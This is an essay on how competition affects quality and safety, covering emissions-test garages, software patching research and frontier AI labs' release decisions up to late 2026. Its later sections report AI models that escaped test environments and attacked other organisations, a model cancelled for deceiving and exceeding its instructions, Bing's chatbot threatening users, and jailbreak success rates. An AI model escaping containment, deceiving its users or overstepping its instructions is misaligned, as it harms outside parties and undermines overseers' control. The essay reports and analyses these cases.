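In New York State, private garages test whether cars' pollution controls work. The state sets the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. Car owners mainly want to pass, and a garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business, which can be worth over $2,000 a year. If the garage passes a car that should have failed, everyone else breathes the pollution.

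In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, each extra rival removed about one in 80 failures. The first rival had roughly three times this effect, and further rivals kept raising the pass rate up to about the sixth. The researchers estimated that without rivals this close, garages would have failed at least 39,000 more cars over the four years.

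Garages might have more rivals in places where people drive cleaner cars, so the researchers controlled for each car's model, age and mileage and for its neighbourhood. They also made several comparisons that point to cheating:

| Comparison | Effect of each extra nearby garage on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| Garages open to the public | +0.09 points |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | −0.82 points |
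| Cars from 2000 or earlier, whose tests were easier to manipulate | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Established garages | +0.07 points |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 points |

Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles have no customers to lose. They passed fewer cars where more garages were nearby, so being in a crowded area doesn't seem to raise pass rates by itself.

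The third and fourth rows depend on a detail of the test. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has since been driven far enough for a reliable test. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two of these indicators unset, while newer cars could pass with no more than one unset. Competition affected only the older cars, which were easier to pass dishonestly. Newer cars may also have had fewer faults to hide, but pass rates dropped sharply at the 2001 model year, the first covered by the stricter rule.

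New garages reacted most to competition. They were stricter than established garages when they had no rival nearby, but more lenient when they had five or more rivals. About three quarters of new garages left the market within two years. They couldn't attract customers with a discount because the state fixed the price. This is some evidence that laggards take more risks when they need to win customers quickly. It is less clear that the new garages had nothing to lose, because a fine could also put them out of business.

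Bennett and colleagues caution that their results don't prove causation, because garages choose where to open. Still, the pattern is hard to explain without competition for customers. For example, rivals had almost no effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Competition can also reduce bad conduct. Chen, Su and colleagues found that it deterred corporate misconduct by making violations more damaging to the company. In *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026), Huffman, Pierce and colleagues found that American car dealers chose the less profitable of two bonus contracts 20 percent of the time, which cost them an average of $18,453 a year. Dealers who faced more competition made this mistake much less often. The dealers bore the losses from their own mistakes, whereas most of the harm from a lenient garage fell on the public.

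### When buyers want safety and can see it

Crash-test ratings give car manufacturers a reason to compete on safety. The US government has crashed new cars and published the results since the late 1970s, which lets buyers compare protection they couldn't judge in a showroom. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Many models did badly at first, and manufacturers strengthened later versions. Some reinforced mainly the driver's side, so the institute began to rate the passenger's side too.

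Manufacturers evidently cared about the ratings, and some improved little beyond what the ratings measured. This history doesn't show how much rivalry contributed to the improvement, since a manufacturer without close rivals might also want to avoid a bad score. The case for competition is stronger if buyers act on what they learn. Geng and Shi found that Chinese buyers generally ignored recalls, but bought fewer of the affected cars when official news outlets reported a safety-related recall in the United States. They also cite a study of American car sales from 1970 to 1978, which found that recalls reduced sales, especially when the fault was severe.

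Economic theory supports this. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the further a company's care tends to fall below the level that would be best for society. But the emissions tests show that giving buyers this kind of information isn't enough, because drivers could tell which garages were strict and wanted to avoid them.

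| Kind of quality | Do buyers want it? | Can they see it? | Likely effect of closer competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash protection with published ratings | Yes | Yes | More of it |
| Careful manufacture of generic drugs | Yes | Hardly | Less of it |
| Strict emissions tests | No | Yes | Less of it |

The last two problems need different remedies. Better information could help patients and the pharmacies that buy drugs for them, but it would only help car owners find a more lenient garage. AI developers could likewise seek lenient auditors if they were free to choose and pay their own. An auditor with many competitors might worry that a strict report would send the developer elsewhere. New York's experience with newer cars suggests that a test that is harder to manipulate can limit this leniency, even when testers compete for customers.

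## Software releases and security patches

A software company can correct a fault with one update, called a patch, and send it to every customer at almost no extra cost, whereas a car manufacturer has to repair each car separately. This gives the software company a reason to release a program early and repair it later. Competition could therefore affect both how many faults a program has at release and how quickly the company repairs them.

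### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a company that can release a program early with more bugs or later with fewer. Because a patch costs about the same to develop for a thousand customers as for a million, a company with a larger market has more reason to release early and patch afterwards.

Suppose a software company earns an extra $10 per customer by releasing six months early, but a bug costs it $4 per customer in refunds and lost goodwill. Fixing the bug after release also costs $2 million more in total than fixing it beforehand. Releasing early is then worthwhile if the company has more than about 333,000 customers. If the product were physical and each unit cost an extra $12 to repair after sale, the company would lose $6 per unit by releasing early, however many it sold. Arora and colleagues likewise found that market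 size does not affect the quality of physical goods.

They also found that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Its high price leaves it with fewer customers, and so with less reason to release early. Customers may be better off with a flawed program now than a sound one in six months, so a buggy early release is not always a sign of cutting corners. This argument is weaker when bugs harm outsiders, for instance when criminals take over insecure computers to attack other people.

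An earlier version of the paper, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), includes a competitor. Of the two firms, the one that offers customers more value always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm spends more on patches. This supports the idea that rivalry leads to buggier releases, but it is a mathematical result, not a finding about real release dates.

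Getting better at repair can also encourage earlier release, which is another example of risk compensation. If the extra cost of repairing the bug after release fell from $2 million to $1 million in the example, early release would be worthwhile with only about 167,000 customers.

Most AI companies run their models on their own servers, which makes repair even easier. *Patching the Cloud* uses a model to compare a software company that does this with one whose customers run the program themselves. In the model, the first company earns the most by releasing earlier than the second, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them, even though it pays a larger share of the costs of defects.

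Early release can also help a company find bugs, because users report errors. But August and Niculescu (2013) modelled how companies use these reports and found that delaying release is sometimes better.

### How competitors affect the time to patch

Security flaws, which are weaknesses that attackers can exploit, can affect several companies' products at once, and the number of companies affected varies by flaw. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used this variation to estimate how competitors affect the speed at which companies repair, or patch, their software. They found that companies patched faster when competitors shared the flaw, and also when companies in other markets did.

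An earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that competition for customers brought patches forward by 52 days on average, because users can compare companies that sell similar products and punish the slower ones. It estimated that the threat of disclosure brought them forward by about 24 days. The first company to release a patch also reveals the flaw, which leaves the other companies' customers exposed.

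The same version found that companies with 10 percent higher sales released patches about 2.5 days sooner. That fits the theory that a patch costs the same to develop however many customers a company has, so a company with more customers gains more from it.

An advantage of the method is that it compares how companies respond to particular flaws. But a flaw that many companies share may attract more attention from security researchers and attackers, which could speed up patches even without competition. Still, *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of ten popular Windows programs, found that when two programs shared flawed code, their patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days.

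Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found the opposite effect of competition among web browsers. Browsers are free, and their makers earn money mainly from search engines and advertising, so they compete on quality instead of price. In Jo's model, users who are willing to switch divide themselves among browsers in proportion to how secure each one is. Each maker then chooses a security level of

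*s* = √((1 − *B*) · (*a*/φ) · (*n* − 1)/*n*²),

where *n* is the number of makers, *a* is the revenue per user, φ is the cost of security, and *B* is the share of users who never switch. If nothing else changes, the number of makers has the following effect:

| Number of browser makers | Security of each browser, compared with two makers |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 87% |
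| 8 | 66% |

A browser maker with a monopoly spends nothing on security because its users have no other browser to switch to. A second maker creates a reason to invest, but additional makers weaken that reason. If all users are willing to switch, making a browser 1 percent more secure wins its maker about 0.25 percent of the market when there are two makers, but only 0.11 percent when there are eight. Tsoy's model of firms that build on the same language model similarly predicts that adding firms reduces how much each spends on safety.

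Jo tested the prediction on 586 cases in which a browser maker patched a flaw between 2007 and 2016. Makers took 100 days on average to release a patch, and about 5 days less when they had one fewer competitor. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and also finds that a more concentrated market can speed up patches.

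This evidence has two weaknesses. At any given time, every maker faced the same number of competitors, so the estimate depends on comparing different periods. Jo allowed for a steady trend, but other changes in the industry could still explain part of the result. Three quarters of the cases involved Internet Explorer, so the study describes Microsoft much better than it describes other companies.

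The results for dominant browsers are less clear. Jo concludes that makers with a very large market share patch more slowly, but the estimates support this only when there are few competitors. They imply that a browser with at least 40 percent of users received slower patches when there were four makers in the market, but received them at least as quickly as other browsers when there were seven, which is close to the average.

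Patch speed seems to depend more on public disclosure of flaws than on the number of competitors. Jo found that software makers released patches about 50 days sooner for flaws that became public on schedule. Part of this difference may arise because quick patches lead to early disclosure, since one of the study's sources, Google's Project Zero, publishes details of a flaw once a patch is available. However, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, which used different data, also found that disclosure makes companies patch faster.

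### Why the studies disagree

The two studies measured competition differently. Arora and colleagues looked at whether competitors had the same flaw, which lets customers compare how companies handle it, while Jo counted the companies in one market. Arora and colleagues also used data from an earlier period, 2000 to 2003, and covered many kinds of software. A company might hurry to patch a flaw before a rival does, yet have less reason to invest in security as more companies enter its market.

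How companies make money could matter too. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2024) models two companies whose products attract more hackers as they gain customers. In the model, security work both deters hackers and blocks attacks. If a company halves the share of weaknesses it leaves unfixed, half as many hackers find an attack worthwhile and each attempt is half as likely to succeed, so successful attacks fall by three quarters.

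Companies that charge for their products still invest too little in security. A company that cuts its price gains customers, but the larger customer base attracts hackers, which makes the product less appealing. Better security weakens this effect, so price cuts win more customers and the companies compete harder on price. Each company invests less in security to avoid this price competition. They underinvest more when customers would lose more from a breach.

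If advertising pays for free products, security is instead a way to attract users. If enough users can judge security, companies may even spend more on it than is best for society. But this doesn't explain why Jo found that having more competitors slowed patches for free browsers. De Cornière and Taylor compare a monopoly with a market of two companies, while the browser market had four to eight makers.

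Both patching studies also measured only speed, so a company that released a faulty patch in a hurry would appear to have improved. Hurley (2022) describes a patch from the software company VMware that attackers could bypass, and five fixes from the computer maker Dell that still left users open to attack. Jerry Murphy of the research firm Nemertes told Hurley that when companies develop software rapidly, they test it less fully. These examples don't show that competitors caused the haste, because attackers also pressure companies to release patches quickly.

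Evidence from real patches suggests that competition can speed up repair, though the browser study suggests the opposite. The prediction that competition also makes companies release earlier, with more bugs, comes from a model.

### When a patch is too late

If competition causes more flaws but also faster patches, the faster patches might not make up for the additional flaws. Suppose each flaw does one unit of harm a day until the developer patches it. One developer releases a product with one flaw and patches it after 100 days, the average in the browser study. Another faces more competition, so it releases a product with two flaws but patches them 52 days sooner. The table compares the total harm in four invented situations.

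| Situation | One flaw, patched after 100 days | Two flaws, patched after 48 days |
|---|---|---|
| The patch stops the harm immediately | 100 | 96 |
| Users take another 60 days to install it | 160 | 216 |
| Each flaw also does 200 units of harm at once | 300 | 496 |
| The patch doesn't work on existing copies, which people use for 1,000 days | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Faster patching makes up for the second flaw only in the first situation. In the others, most of the harm happens before the patch or continues after it, so releasing the patch sooner helps less.

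Users often delay installing patches. As *Network Security* points out, an update protects only the people who install it, while disclosing the flaw helps attackers work out how to exploit it. A patch can therefore leave users who don't install it in more danger than before. Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo found that news of a severe flaw did not prompt firms to install updates, though firms that hosted their websites on cloud platforms could update sooner. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) describes a city where an audit found 1,500 to 2,000 vulnerabilities, some almost a year old.

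Attackers may also be getting faster. According to CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026), the security company Rapid7 found that the median time between a serious flaw's publication and its appearance on a US government list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. Rapid7 sells protection against such attacks, so its figures deserve some caution.

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can avoid the installation delay by replacing the model for everyone at once, but this doesn't undo harm that has already happened. If an AI agent deletes a company's only copy of its records, a better version the next day won't bring them back. If a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, that person still has them after the developer fixes the fault. Fixing the model can prevent such harm from happening again, but it can't replace testing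 beforehand.

Repair is even less useful once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old version, and people who want to misuse the model have the most reason to do so. The developer can publish a safer version, but unlike the firms in the release model of Choi and colleagues, it can't withdraw the unsafe one.

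A developer could first offer a model only on its own servers, where it can still fix faults, and publish the weights after it has found and corrected the serious ones. Close competition could make this harder, because a rival that publishes its weights immediately may attract the users who want to run a model themselves.

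## How AI companies have behaved as rivals drew close

In November 2026 the two leading AI developers were almost level, though the gap between their models depended on the test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Astra matched Fable on the ECI, an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, Fable scored 65 and Astra 62. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that models have to explore, Fable scored 79 percent and Astra 70 under standard conditions, but Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Meta was further back, with its Muse Wonder model scoring 44 on the Artificial Analysis index.

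These scores compare released models. Developers also have stronger models they haven't released, so outsiders can't tell how close the companies are internally.

The dates of releases and safety reports are mostly public, but the reasons behind them are harder to establish. Companies tend to give flattering reasons, and the employees who contradict them often speak anonymously or have resigned in protest.

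### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. The company said it took this long partly because of the danger of a race. It had also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up other developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI released the model without the extra delay.

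Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, five weeks before the model's official launch. Microsoft was far behind Google in search and hoped to win some of its users. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love to a journalist, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. Microsoft's early release partly undid OpenAI's long wait, the best-known case of restraint by a leading AI developer.

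Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially kept it for safety research. When the company began to offer Claude more widely in March 2023, it said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, implying that a release would now do less to push the frontier forward. Anthropic had given up the chance to launch a popular chatbot before OpenAI did, which makes its explanation more convincing than a promise that required no sacrifice.

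Google's behaviour changed more visibly. It had shown its conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the public. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Google executives had told staff the company had to be more careful than a start-up because a chatbot that made things up could damage its reputation. The same month, the New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation with plans to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept and to speed up reviews of whether new products were fair and ethical.

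Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tried it before launch had called it a pathological liar and asked the company not to release it. The report also said that a manager had overruled a risk assessment by her own team. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority, and it labelled Bard an experiment.

This is one of the clearer cases of a company accepting more risk after a rival moved ahead, because the company had held back a similar product a year earlier. But rivalry isn't the only explanation. ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes, and that might have led even a company with no competitors to change its mind about the reputational risk.

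### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported two months later that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

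Days after the launch, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In July 2023 OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never provided it. This testimony is unusually useful because companies rarely disclose their safety budgets, and most of the reporting is about speed.

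In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed GPT-4o's testing to beat Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

Testing time seems to have shrunk further. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model before its planned launch, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had made little use of a demanding test in which it trains a version of a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task.

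OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. To fit six months of testing into a week, automation alone would have to make testing about 26 times as fast. That is possible for a fixed list of questions that a computer can ask and mark. It is less plausible for exploratory testing, where a person might discover what to ask only after two months. But o3 may have needed less testing than GPT-4 because OpenAI had already tested its predecessor, a similar model.

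Several companies also published their safety findings late. Developers usually describe their tests and the remaining risks in a document called a system card or model card.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | None |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's deep research tool | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
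| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, because it didn't consider it a frontier model. Much of the system card for GPT-4o concerned voice features that OpenAI was still introducing when it published the card. Google said that its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a card, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but hadn't published the results.

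When a report comes out late, customers and outside researchers can't check the company's judgment while the product is new, though the delay doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor. In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro within two days of each other, both with model cards. Competition between the companies was at least as close by then, but European and Californian rules on publishing safety information had also advanced. Regulation may have had more effect than the closeness of the race on whether the cards appeared.

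### When a rival catches up

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price, and anyone could download it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new competition invigorating and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He also told users that the company would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years.

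OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. Altman had announced three days before DeepSeek's R1 appeared that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so its release date is not evidence that OpenAI was responding to DeepSeek. The deep research tool, released on 2 February, is more likely to have been accelerated, although its timing alone can't show that it was.

R1 had weak protections. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on several models, using a standard method for getting past safeguards. R1 complied with all 50, GPT-4o with 86 percent, and an early version of OpenAI's o1 with 26 percent. A company trying to catch up may have spent little on safety, but GPT-4o's score shows that a leader's model could also have weak protections.

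The effect on capability investment is easier to see in OpenAI's response to Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks in November 2025. Altman declared a code red of his own and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to press reports of his memo, this meant delaying work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December with a safety document, and said the model had been in development for many months. A rival's advance led OpenAI to put more effort into its main product, as the escape-competition effect predicts. OpenAI is known to have delayed other products to do this, but not to have cut back on safety.

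OpenAI has also delayed a release for safety while a rival went ahead. It had planned to publish the weights of a model in July 2025, partly to answer criticism that Chinese companies were ahead in open models. On 11 July, the day the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model, Altman postponed the release for more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI then trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, a demanding kind of test that the Financial Times had found it neglecting. That version was still less capable than o3, which people could already use through OpenAI. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August.

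### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the general public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

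Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public may be the best example of a developer using its lead to be cautious. If a rival had already been selling an equally capable model, the decision would have protected far fewer people. Anthropic gave up sales to most of its customers, and the benefit went largely to people who use other companies' software. A week later, OpenAI offered its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to users it had vetted, which suggests that a cautious form of release can also spread between rivals.

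Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit the release at first. Mythos was expensive to run, and the company charged five times as much for it as for its best generally available model. A shortage of computing power could have made a wide release difficult regardless of the risk. The announcement also drew attention to the model's abilities. Because a limited release suited both safety and Anthropic's business interests, the episode doesn't show how much the company would have sacrificed for safety if the two had conflicted.

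### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter gives as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's values are close enough to its own, and it has never announced that a rival met the condition.

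OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what protections it requires before release. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

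The argument for the clause is that one company's restraint does little good once the same danger is available elsewhere. But if several companies adopt such a clause, each can use the others' laxity to justify relaxing its own safeguards until all are equally lax, as in Polborn's model. Unlike in that model, a second dangerous system can add to the risk, because it can reach more people or fail in a different way. OpenAI's conditions should slow this loosening of safeguards, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

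Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. A later version allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had passed the same danger level without equivalent protections. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop even if rivals did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

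According to Time, Anthropic promises in the new policy to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic said it would publish regular reports on its models' risks and distinguish what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the technology.

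The promise to delay closely fits the 2013 race model because it makes caution depend on having a lead. A developer that is level with its rival can't easily call itself the leader, so the promise is weakest when competition is closest. Anthropic defends this by arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could end up in front. That argument is reasonable if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies safer, but much less so if it mainly makes them hurry.

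The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both spoken in favor of a joint pause. Fudenberg and Koh report that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better for the world but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Neither statement committed its speaker to anything, because competitors hadn't agreed to pause. But the statements suggest that both leaders saw their problem as the one in the payoff table for two evenly matched developers, where both would rather test but each releases.

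### Pledges, resignations and rogue models in 2026

By August 2026 the race seemed to have slowed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had made no formal deal. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their release, so the companies may have been waiting for the government as much as for each other. OpenAI also said that month that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

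The pause was short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. By then it was known that OpenAI models had broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

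Two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a New York Times report based partly on the emails. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. This is stronger evidence than most insider testimony because journalists saw messages written before anyone knew how the tests would end. It shows that OpenAI put a deadline ahead of a precaution. The executives didn't mention a rival, although competition may well have been the reason for the deadline.

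Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, considered OpenAI's security typical of a lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its competitors than strengthening its own systems (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company took every report seriously, had slowed some development and knew it had to improve faster. Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and attacked other computers, so the problem wasn't limited to one company's management.

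There is also evidence that OpenAI's security was weak before the race began. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. At that time, Google hadn't yet declared its code red, and few companies were selling anything similar. A young, fast-growing company can neglect security even without pressure from a close competitor.

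Two resignations that autumn drew attention to the same issue. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September and, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), accused both his own company and OpenAI of racing. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture broken. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Both men knew their companies well, but people who resign in protest aren't a fair sample of staff, because those who think the balance is about right usually stay and say nothing.

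Days after Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other labs. At the time, demand for Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The shortage gave OpenAI another reason to slow down, because it would give up less by pausing than a company with chips to spare.

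On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and warning that groups of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did, and that Altman made a similar promise the same day. Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the essay. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei's proposals would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

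Amodei proposed slowing down, but *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) explains that he thought democracies could do so only by as much as their companies' lead over those in authoritarian states, above all China. Even if the American companies were level with each other, they could therefore use that lead to slow down, if they agreed to. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. The companies did have a strong interest in appearing responsible, because some politicians were calling for a ban on the most advanced AI.

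OpenAI soon made a more expensive decision. On 28 September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is good evidence that a company can hold back a product while a rival is close behind or level. But customers also dislike a model that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, so the decision may be weak evidence of how companies handle dangers that fall only on people who aren't their customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its next Astra model came only about a month later than planned.

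The White House accord followed a day later. It is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists board oversight among the accord's terms, and Basu reports that it is one page long and refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

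By mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had released new leading models. The public record therefore contains no clear sign of a slowdown, though the companies may have kept their word, since nobody had defined "slow" and they might otherwise have moved even faster. Amodei published a second essay on the subject around the start of December. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include outside evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over all the work of improving AI. A legal speed limit would address the difficulty Amodei had raised at Davos, because a company that obeyed it could expect its American rivals to do the same.

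### The case for a race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that rivalry can raise safety standards. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which a company at the frontier adopts a good practice, customers and staff come to expect it, and competitors copy it to avoid looking worse. Being at the frontier matters to the argument because a company with a weak product would have little influence over others.

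The history of safety policies gives some support to the idea that rival AI companies copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. But some of this apparent imitation was probably a response to governments. Britain asked companies to publish their policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks.

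Protections against biological weapons are a harder test of companies' commitment to safety, because few customers will pay for them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon. In July OpenAI activated its own stricter protections for a new ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution. Both companies faced intense competition and still took on the extra expense of protecting people who weren't their customers.

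Anthropic's safety filters, which screen for dangerous questions and answers, have become less expensive to run. In tests published in early 2025, they cut the success rate of attempts to trick Claude from 86 percent to 4.4 percent but raised computing costs by about 24 percent. A version that Anthropic described a year later added only about 1 percent. Such research weakens the tradeoff between safety and performance, which makes it easier for a company in a close race to keep its protections and gives its rivals a method they can copy.

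The companies have done more safety research in absolute terms. Google DeepMind's team for the safety of advanced AI reported in August 2024 that it had nearly doubled in size, growing by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. Stephen McAleese estimated in a survey of the whole field that the number of technical AI safety researchers rose from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Much of this growth came after ChatGPT intensified the race.

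But not every company's team grew. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working there on the safety of very advanced AI had left. Capability spending has also risen much faster than the number of safety researchers. If more powerful models are harder to make safe (a high θ in Jensen and colleagues' formula), doubling the number of researchers could still leave the public less safe. No leading developer publishes enough budget detail to show what share goes to safety.

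Rivals have also helped each other. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems such as deception and willingness to assist with misuse, and both published the results. Such tests can reveal faults that a company's own staff overlooked, and a rival has a strong incentive to search thoroughly.

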